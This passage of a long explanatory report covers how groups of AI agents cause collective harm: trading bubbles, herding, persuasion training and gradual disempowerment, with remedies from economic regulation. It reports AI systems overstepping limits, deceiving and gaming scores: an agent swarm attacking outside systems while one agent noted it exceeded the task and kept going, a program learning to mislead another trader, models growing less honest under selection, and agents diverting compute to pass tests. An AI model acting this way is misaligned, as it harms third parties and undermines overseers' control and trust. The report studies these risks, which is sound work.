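The instructions given to AI agents can also contribute to price bubbles. Ouyang and Sui found that agents expected recent price rises to continue and acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors usually do. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged these habits and larger when prompts encouraged them. A regulator might therefore want every trader to use a prompt that discourages them, but a firm that expects others to keep buying may earn more without one.

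### Sensible agents in a bad crowd

The most worrying result is that a market can form bubbles even when most of the models in it don't form them on their own. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but about half of the mixed markets did, some after a long calm period.

The payments help explain this, because an agent earned more the closer its forecast was to the market price, and nothing if it missed by more than 7. If five agents keep forecasting 200 and a sixth keeps forecasting 60, the price is about 171, so the sixth agent earns nothing even though it is right about the fundamental value.

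In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash also tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but it made the price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. Similarly, hedge funds that rode the technology boom earned more than those that resisted it.

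### Herding and shared mistakes

Agents that rely on their own information might be less likely to join such a rush. Hansen and Lee tested this by repeating an experiment with 32 financial professionals. Each participant had a private clue about an asset's value and could see what others had done. Someone who follows the crowd against their own clue adds no new information to the market. If many people do this, a few early mistakes can mislead everyone.

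The four language models acted on their private clues in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46 to 51 per cent. Hansen and Lee think that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But the models relied too much on their own clues and sometimes ignored useful information in other people's trades. They also made far fewer rational choices when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad.

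This experiment gave each agent its own clue. In real markets, many agents may use the same model and read the same news. Suppose that 1,000 investors each take advice that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their advisers err independently, about 100 investors make a mistake and the other 900 can trade against them. If all the advice comes from copies of one model with the same information, all 1,000 investors are wrong together 10 per cent of the time. A test for herding would miss this because none of the investors is copying the others.

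Hansen and Lee do not address this danger, but Federal Reserve officials have raised it. Michael Barr warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Lisa Cook (2026) cites the herding experiment as encouraging but also lists more closely correlated trading among AI's dangers.

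Using a variety of models would only partly help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that different models can still herd unless the environments in which they interact are independent. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which most models copied the analyst's rating in a report, even when it was fake. A single false rating could push many agents the same way, whichever companies had built them.

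Some agents may learn to plant such information. In another simulation that Ren and colleagues review, a trading program controlled a language model's posts on a social network. It learned to mislead a trader that followed the posts' mood, and this raised its own profit by about 50 per cent.

### Training a model to win an audience

A firm can also train a model directly on whether its messages persuade people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what else this training changes. The title comes from Scott Alexander's essay about competitors who sacrifice something they value to get ahead.

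El and Zou had small versions of two models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two pitches per product. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They used the same method for the election and social media tasks, with simulated voters and users.

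Afterwards they had each trained model compete with its untrained version, and used another model, GPT-4o, to check for false or harmful content. The table shows the results of training that included the comments. If the two versions did equally well, the trained model would get 50 per cent of the audience's choices.

| Task and model | Trained model's share | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
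|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which sound larger. For example, the 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but these figures come from different training runs. Still, harm increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In the other comparison, Llama's disinformation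 on social media fell.

Nobody rewarded the models for lying, but selection can still favour false claims. As in the orchards, careful behaviour can disappear without anyone deciding against it. Suppose 5 per cent of pitches contain a false claim, and a false pitch beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of the winning pitches will then be false. If each new model imitates the winners exactly, the share reaches about 25 per cent after ten rounds.

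GPT-4o mini simulated the audiences, so the models may have learned to please it rather than people. El and Zou checked this for one case by showing real people pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost the same share as among simulated customers. The gain in persuasion therefore seems real, at least for product descriptions.

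The experiment leaves out what happens after the sale. A customer who finds that a camera is not waterproof can return it and leave a bad review, which gives the seller a reason to be honest. Voters and readers often don't find out that a claim was false, so the result is more worrying for elections and news than for camera sales.

### Does aligning each agent align the group?

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned. The petrol stations show that this is possible. Each program can serve its owner perfectly while the two together make drivers pay more, and neither contains a fault for its developer to fix. The higher price results from the programs' combined behaviour, without any cartel deciding on it.

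The argument depends on whom each agent is meant to serve. A pricing program that gave customers' interests as much weight as its owner's would have no reason to collude, but few firms would install it. When agents serve rival firms, making them more loyal to their owners can make collusion easier, because an agent that reliably pursues long-run profit tends to keep prices high.

In "Moloch's Bargain", competition made individual models less honest, so retesting each model after training could reveal the problem. But testing models one at a time would not have revealed the bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets, where some agents followed a trend only because others did.

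Großmann also cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, pressure to conform pushed a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each held by default. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the agents were fully aligned to begin with.

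One real incident shows how a group can affect its members. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026, one of them noted that this went beyond the intended task, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". People in laboratory markets gave a similar excuse for harmful trades, saying that somebody else would make them anyway. But an agent that knowingly exceeds its task is not well aligned, so the incident is not a case of good agents producing a bad group.

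The German petrol study is still the best evidence from outside the laboratory that individually acceptable agents can cause collective harm, but the software it studied predates current language models. In finance, the flash crash involved much simpler programs. Language models have traded real money in small public contests, but Ren and colleagues found that researchers have studied the danger to whole markets almost entirely in simulations. None of the studies they reviewed measured herding among AI agents in live trading or recorded coordination between agents at different firms. To detect either, a regulator would need trading records from many firms.

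## Could an economy run by AI stop serving people without anyone intending it?

AI agents now set prices and trade for human owners, who still need human staff and customers. Those owners would need people less if AI systems came to do most of the work, run most of the government and produce most of what people read and watch. People could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI took over their roles, a process called gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), think it could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning it.

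Their argument has five steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on.
2. AI will become able to supply most of this better or more cheaply than people can.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to use AI wherever it does better, even if their leaders would rather not.
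4. As firms, governments and cultures come to depend less on people, they will have less reason to serve them.
5. Each system shapes the others, so people who lose influence over one will find it harder to correct the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over all three systems. Keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land and energy, so they think people could even go extinct. The third step relies on the kind of competitive pressure that Critch described. The word "partly" in the first step matters most, because laws, habits and sympathy also lead institutions to look after people, and the argument holds only if these are too weak to protect people on their own.

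### From wages to political influence

Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year, and taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. AI then doubles national income but cuts total wages by two-thirds.

| $ billion a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 36 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

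The government's revenue has risen from $26 billion to $42 billion. But suppose it runs a training programme that costs $0.6 billion a year and raises wages by 5 per cent. Before AI, the programme added $3 billion to wages and $0.9 billion to tax revenue, so it more than paid for itself. Now it adds $1 billion to wages and recovers only half its cost in tax, so a finance minister who looks only at the budget will close it.

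Workers also have less to bargain with. A month-long general strike used to cost the government $1.5 billion in tax on wages alone, and now it costs $0.5 billion while the machines keep running. The owners of AI can threaten to move their data centres abroad unless the government drops a rule that slows automation. If the government gives in, firms replace more workers, wages fall again, and the next threat is harder to resist, even if nobody wants workers to lose their influence.

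Once wages fall, the share of tax revenue that comes from them necessarily falls too. It is less certain that people would lose political influence as they paid less tax, because they could still vote. Pensioners in rich democracies, for example, benefit considerably from public budgets although most of them no longer work.

### What oil did to other states

Some governments live largely on income that their citizens do not produce, usually from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, partly because their rulers gain little by educating people whose work they do not need.

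But the pattern has large exceptions. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The Intelligence Curse suggests that when other countries' revenue starts to look like that of these states, the curse is taking hold. But revenue alone can't be a reliable sign, because it looks so similar in Norway and Congo.

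Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Even without democracy, some rulers spend resource wealth on their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog argue that the threat of revolt explains such differences, because it led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to win support by providing public services.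 *Position* (2026) uses the oil analogy to argue for taxing AI early, but its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is very hard to believe given Oman's record.

A government can also try to make its people's work matter again by building up other industries, but progress has been slow. The Belfer Center reports that several Gulf states have introduced taxes, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates now need a higher oil price than in 2016 to cover their imports and the money foreign workers send home.

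Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and put down uprisings with autonomous drones. The comparison with oil-rich states probably understates this danger, since every oil-rich ruler has needed human soldiers, who may refuse to shoot. Norway's democracy has survived a great deal of oil money, but most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show that a democracy can survive when hardly anyone's work is needed.

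In another respect, the analogy may overstate the danger. A government that owns an oil field can live on the income for decades, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition forces down the price of AI, more of the benefit will go to its users, leaving less easy income for anyone to capture.

### People would still own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AI systems earn no wages, people as a whole would lose no income, because everything the systems produce would belong to whoever owns them. Even if AI systems could earn and keep money, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that to people. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration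 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This objection convincingly rebuts the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor, but it doesn't show that a worker without savings would be safe. Small owners may not be safe either. Suppose an investor controls a company with 51 per cent of its shares and makes it pay $200 million too much to a supplier that the investor owns outright. The investor loses $102 million as a shareholder but gains $200 million as the supplier's owner, while the other shareholders lose $98 million. Courts in many countries forbid this, but small owners are protected only as long as large owners can't control the courts and legislators.

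AI might also make ownership more concentrated. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everybody tells the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. Companies now tend to become clumsy as they grow, but a company run by AI could copy its managers whenever it needed more. The fastest-growing company would keep buying the rest until everyone held shares, some of them tiny, in a single conglomerate. The scenario assumes that no government blocks the mergers. A reply argues that even people whose small stakes were valuable would be at the mercy of the largest owners, who could influence laws, charge monopoly prices for something everyone needs, or use force.

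Voters could prevent much of this by taxing large owners and limiting mergers, but only if elections could still change who governs and what governments do. A president who loses an election usually leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would not help them stay, but automated forces might obey whoever commands them. Drago and Laine add that a country which taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that did not. Large companies can also organise and fund political campaigns more easily than the public can. Voters therefore have reason to act early, while elections still work, as Norway did by building its institutions before the oil money came.

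### Would honest advisers help?

A truthful AI adviser could warn people that they were losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies. These leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they have strong reason to ask where things are heading. They therefore seem unlikely to keep competing until they have all lost power.

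David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied to arguments of this kind in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user leaves the user competing with everybody else. The growers with loyal advisers had this problem, and it is worse when some of the people who would have to sign an agreement ignore the advice.

People may also not want the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the version of the story it finds most plausible, in which about 20 companies build frontier AI and hundreds of others adapt those models for particular customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Companies that sell blunter advisers lose business, and people who keep using those advisers become an unpopular minority. This requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time, which the essay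 considers unlikely because people would have millions of capable AI systems working on the problem.

The point about a few dozen leaders seems right, but the protection it describes is mainly for the leaders. A prime minister warned in time by an adviser may preserve the government's power while the public still loses its own.

People can also delegate a decision without losing influence over it. Someone who lets a good manager invest their savings may end up better off, and can still dismiss the manager. Letting AI make decisions is dangerous when people can no longer check the results or take the decisions back.

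### Do firms need human customers?

An economy without wages would not necessarily collapse for lack of customers, because total sales depend on how much money people have to spend rather than on how many people have it. A hundred investors with $1 million each can spend as much as a million households with $100 each. The investors will buy different things, so a supermarket chain may close while a rocket company expands.

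Drago and Laine argue that firms and governments could also trade largely among themselves. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. Such a loop can run for a long time, but somebody has to want what it achieves. If that somebody is a wealthy owner who hopes to settle Mars or a state that wants more weapons, some people are still in charge. The economy would stop serving anyone only if AI systems directed it towards ends that no person shares, or if its owners kept expanding their companies just because their rivals did.

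### Would people notice and resist?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs join unions, vote for new parties and go on strike, and their opponents organise too. The expectation of powerful AI could set off such conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

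This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but a good outcome is still not certain. A government that fears unrest may respond with generous welfare or with more surveillance, as the oil states show.

A loss would be hardest for people to notice in culture. Sahoo (2026) observes in *Memetic Capture* that harmful customs have tended to die out because they weaken the communities that practise them. A sect that forbids eating, for example, would soon lose all its members. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful idea going without this check. Because culture also shapes what people want, they might come to like the result and see no reason to resist it.

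People with money still choose what to watch and read, though, and those whom AI manipulates may do visibly badly, which would discourage others from copying them. But if Sahoo is right, satisfied audiences would not prove that nothing was wrong. Sahoo therefore proposes an index that combines how much of popular culture people make, how much of it people select, how often they talk to one another instead of to AI, and how varied AI's output is. Sahoo would let citizens' assemblies decide how much each part should count.

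### Can prices keep AI agents in line?

Ownership protects people only if the machines do what their owners want. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) asks whether market prices could help ensure that they do. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views are his own.

In Pinter's model, each firm lets an AI agent decide how to use the firm's computing power. The agent pursues both the firm's profit and a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing software tests without writing software that works. It diverts computing power to raising the score until the expected profit lost by diverting more would outweigh the gain in score.

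Prices discourage diversion. When agents everywhere divert more computing power, less is left for useful work and firms want fewer workers. Wages fall, so it becomes cheaper to hire people to work with the remaining computing power, and each unit of it earns more. In Pinter's illustration, halving the useful computing power raises the value of the last unit by about 74 per cent. Agents that care about profit then have more reason to return to useful work.

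A shared risk works against this. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys much of what all firms produce, for example because agents attack other firms' systems. Such a disaster wipes out profits but not the agent's score. As it becomes more likely, an agent gains less by working for profit, so it diverts more, which makes the disaster more likely.

In the illustration, let *b* be the share of computing power that agents divert and *m* the share of profits that firms can expect to keep after allowing for the risk. Agents stop diverting where

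*m* × 0.2/(1 − *b*)^0.8 = 0.023/(0.1 + *b*).

The left side is the expected profit from a small increase in useful work, and the right side is the gain in score from a small increase in diversion. Without the shared risk, *m* is 1 and agents divert about 1.4 per cent. With it, *m* falls as *b* rises, and three levels of diversion satisfy the equation. The other columns follow from Pinter's formulas.

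| Computing power diverted | Chance of the shared loss | Profits firms can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The economy could settle at either the low level or the high one. If agents expect others to divert little, profits look safe and they divert little themselves. If they expect others to divert a great deal, profits look almost worthless, so they pursue the score instead. The middle level, 35 per cent, is a tipping point, because agents who expect slightly more diversion than that will divert more than they expected. Pinter chose these numbers, including a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output, to show that two stable outcomes are possible.

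To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models for three assessments each of a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms. Each of the twelve central assessments led to a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1 and 7 per cent of computing power and a yearly chance of a shared loss between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The shared risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. Some of the more pessimistic scenarios were far worse, and in two of them the chance of loss was about 68 and 83 per cent.

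The mild result is only weakly reassuring, because AI models supplied the figures and nobody measured how much real agents divert. Low diversion was also largely an assumption, since most of the models were asked how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. The calculation shows that the shared risk makes little difference when starting from such low figures.

Pinter's model also leaves out the first step in Kulveit's argument. Its production equation gives workers a fixed share of income no matter how much AI there is, so AI can lower their wages by working badly but can never replace them. The calming effect of prices comes partly from firms needing human workers, and it might be weaker if firms no longer needed them.

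### What early evidence would look like

If AI were starting to weaken workers' position, their share of national income should fall. In the United States, pay and benefits fell from 58 per cent of gross domestic income (all income earned from producing goods and services there) in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Tax Foundation, a think tank, puts the share at 50.4 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, a fall of 1 percentage point in nine months. The average fall over the previous 45 years was about 0.15 points a year.

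The recent fall has been fast, and Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes part of the decline to AI. But nine months is a short time, and about 87 per cent of the fall since 1980 had happened by the autumn of 2025. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to globalisation, which moved well-paid jobs abroad. Popular Information reports that a separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also fell, from 63.9 per cent in early 2000, well before modern AI, to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

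Company owners do not receive all the income that does not go to employees. National accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Rental income grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent, and the think tank ITIF blames a housing shortage for this. Gross income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so a boom in AI chips that last only a few years could lower the pay share without making anyone richer. And workers can become better off while their share falls, if their pay rises but total income rises faster.

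Stronger evidence would show pay falling fastest in the industries that used the most AI, governments collecting a smaller share of their revenue from workers, and those governments then cutting schools or training that voters wanted to keep. The American figures cover only pay, and they don't separate industries that use AI from the rest.

The start of this process might also not show up in employment figures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let the assistant's judgement replace their own, and the teams still win business because they are faster, work could stop reflecting human values even while people held every job.

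Job losses might also come suddenly. In a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and AI replace their staff gradually, but an industry divided between all-human and all-AI firms can switch to AI all at once. Suppose human firms make a product for $100, and AI firms could make it for $150 but cut that cost by 10 per cent a year. For three years the human firms lose no customers. In the fourth, the AI firms' cost drops to $98 and the human firms all start to lose money. People could have seen this coming by tracking the cost of AI, but not by tracking employment in that industry.

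## Which rules have restrained harmful markets and organisations?

Markets and organisations did serious harm long before AI, and people have had some success in restraining them. They have put a price on harm, signed treaties that penalise countries that don't join, managed shared resources together, limited borrowing and trading, and changed who has the final say in a company.

### Charges and the sulphur dioxide market

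A grower in the ten-orchard valley saves $2,000 on balance by not treating their trees. Suppose the county charges $2,500 a year for skipping treatment. If *k* of the other growers treat, a grower who treats still gains *k* − 2 thousand dollars, but one who skips treatment now gains only *k* − 2.5 thousand. Treating is better whatever the others do, so all ten treat, each gains $7,000, and nobody pays the charge. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the charge has to be more than $4,000 for treating to remain the better choice.

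If treatment costs every grower 3, any charge above 2 works. If costs differ, the best charge equals the harm to other growers, which is 9. Suppose treatment costs 5 on a steep plot. It is worth 10 to the valley, but the owner would lose 4 on balance and so would rather pay a charge of 2.5. With a charge of 9, the owner would treat the trees. On a plot where treatment costs 12, the owner would pay the 9 instead, which is the right result because treatment there costs more than the 10 it is worth to the valley.

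Regulators seldom know the harm so precisely, but they can instead cap total pollution and let polluters trade permits. Suppose one power station can cut a ton of pollution for $100 and another for $500. If each must cut one ton, they spend $600 in total. If they can trade, the first cuts two tons for $200 and sells its spare permit to the second for, say, $300, which leaves both better off.

The US Congress created such a market in 1990 for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power stations' emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and owners paid a penalty of $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit. A permit cost $273 at the government's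 2004 auction, so complying was much cheaper than cheating, and nearly everyone complied. Trading cut compliance costs by 15 to 90 per cent, depending on which conventional rule is used for comparison.

About a third of the early reductions came from an unrelated decision to let railways set their own prices, rather than from the market. That decision made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper in the Midwest. Most of the benefit was also unplanned. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimated benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefit came from people breathing in fewer fine particles, and little came from healthier lakes and forests.

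An earlier rule shows why it matters what regulators measure. In the 1970s they limited pollution in the air around power stations, so utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys. These met the local limits by sending the pollution high into the air, and it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. Under the permit market, regulators counted every ton that left the chimney, so a taller one no longer helped utilities comply.

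Regulators had no legal power to lower the market's cap, even as evidence grew that the particles were dangerous. The government tried to do so through a separate rule in 2005, but several states and utilities sued. A court struck the rule down in 2008, partly because it let states trade without limit when the law required each to protect its neighbours' air. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. After a replacement rule restricted trading between states, permits sold for 56 cents in 2012. Pollution did not return, but companies that had cut emissions early and saved their spare permits learned that a government can make such permits worthless.

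### The Montreal Protocol

No world government can impose a charge on countries, so they have to agree among themselves. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Everyone benefits from the ozone layer, so each country had a reason to let the others pay for protecting it.

The Protocol made staying out expensive by banning members from trading in the gases with non-members, and later from importing products that contained them. The orchards show how such bans can work. Suppose each pair of growers also does business worth 0.5 a year to each of them, and that growers who sign a pact to treat their trees stop trading with those who don't sign. If six of the other nine have signed, a grower loses 3 in trade by staying out and 1.5 by signing. The difference of 1.5 is less than the 2 saved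 by not treating, so the grower stays out. If seven have signed, the difference is 2.5, so the grower signs.

A pact like this needs enough members at the start, so the Protocol took effect only once at least 11 members that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out almost 99 per cent of the banned substances. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

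The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). This is hard to test, because so few countries stayed out that members hardly ever had to carry out the threat. The problem was also easier to solve than most. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they developed substitutes at a tolerable price. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, whereas no grower in the valley would benefit from cutting back alone.

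Members were also slow to catch cheating. They relied largely on each government to report its own production, and by 2010 reported production had fallen close to zero. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, so detection worked, but it took about six years.

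### Ostrom's shared pastures and fisheries

Neighbours sometimes protect a shared resource without a government or a treaty. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September, and every boat moved along one place each day so that all had a turn at the best spots. The fisher whose turn it was would soon find anyone who had taken the wrong spot, so enforcement took almost no effort.

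Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most people who must obey the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
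- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government respects their right to make their own rules.
- In large systems, local groups belong to wider ones.

Penalties that start small do little harm when an accusation is false. Suppose the growers fine each other 1 for a first offence, 3 for a second and 5 for a third. Skipping treatment saves 2, so a grower gains by it only the first time. A first false accusation costs an honest grower only 1.

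Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence broadly supported Ostrom's principles. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also tested cooperation in the laboratory. Groups that could not talk earned roughly a fifth of the maximum possible from a shared resource. Those that could talk repeatedly earned about three-quarters, and those that could talk and had chosen their own system of fines earned about nine-tenths. It is harder to tell from field studies whether the rules themselves help, because communities that already trust one another may both adopt good rules and look after their pastures.

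These methods are hard to extend to a large market. A fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, but nobody can watch thousands of firms in dozens of countries, and a newcomer may not care what the others think. A well-run group can also harm outsiders. If several dye works shared a river fairly among themselves, their waste would still kill the fish of the village downstream.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes the difficulty as selection at two levels. Careless growers earn more than careful ones in the same valley and may displace them, but valleys that control their blight may do better than valleys that don't. Rules like Ostrom's help cooperation survive by weakening selection within valleys. Harré proposes using such rules inside firms to keep AI systems working towards the firm's purposes. This extension is theoretical, and it is an open question whether a fine or a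 neighbour's disapproval would influence an AI system as it does a fisher.

### Capital rules and trading halts

Financial regulators try to stop borrowed money from amplifying a fall in prices. In the earlier example, an investor with $100 and leverage of ten had to sell $700 of shares when prices fell by 5 per cent and the lender raised the margin from 10 to 20 per cent. If a rule had required a 20 per cent margin from the start, the investor could have bought only $500 of shares. After the same fall, the shares would be worth $475 and the investor's remaining $75 would meet the margin requirement on $375 of them, so the investor would have to sell only $100.

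Capital rules do the same for banks by making them fund part of their assets with shareholders' money. Under the international rules agreed after the crisis of 2008, shareholders' money must fund at least 3 per cent of a bank's assets, and usually more if the assets are risky. Leverage can therefore still reach 33, and at that level a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of the bank's assets wipes out its shareholders.

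*Bank Capital Redux*, by Òscar Jordà and colleagues, uses records from 17 rich countries since 1870. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a financial crisis, but they recovered from one faster. Many people expect more than this from capital rules, though banks may have held more capital because they were taking more risk, which would hide some of the benefit.

Borrowers can also go where the rules are weaker. Archegos, an American firm that invested one family's money, built huge positions through contracts with several banks, none of which knew how much it had borrowed from the others. When it collapsed in 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion.

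A trading halt, which is a blunter tool, gives buyers time to appear and lenders time to check what their borrowers are worth. The five-second pause that ended the fall in the flash crash of 2010 seems to have worked this way. But a halt also gives people a reason to sell before it begins. Suppose a trader needs cash today and can sell a share for $95. If the market stays open, the price will probably recover to $96 by the afternoon. But there is a 40 per cent chance of a halt, which would leave the trader stuck with the share and cost them $5. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of $0.60 (0.6 × $1) and an expected loss of $2 (0.4 × $5), so the trader sells now, which makes a halt more likely.

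China introduced a rule at the start of 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had done more harm than good.

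The rule probably did not start the falls, since investors were already worried about a slowing economy and a weaker currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But on both days, prices fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming, as one would expect if people were rushing to sell. The two limits were also very close together. American exchanges, which pause trading after falls of 7 and 13 per cent and close after a fall of 20, paused four times in March 2020 without reaching 13 per cent.

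### Does a charter hold?

A company's founders can also restrain it from within, by giving control to people who don't profit from it. OpenAI once had a strict version of this. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes a non-profit parent that controlled the business, caps on what investors and employees could earn, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit.

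On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Four days after his dismissal Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The crisis therefore tested whether the board could enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed, but not whether it could stop a dangerous product.

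OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the company's value depended on employees who could leave. If a safety delay cut the value of a $500 billion company by 5 per cent, staff who owned a fifth of the shares would lose $5 billion. Directors without shares would lose nothing, which is why they are put in charge, but they need the staff to carry out their decisions.

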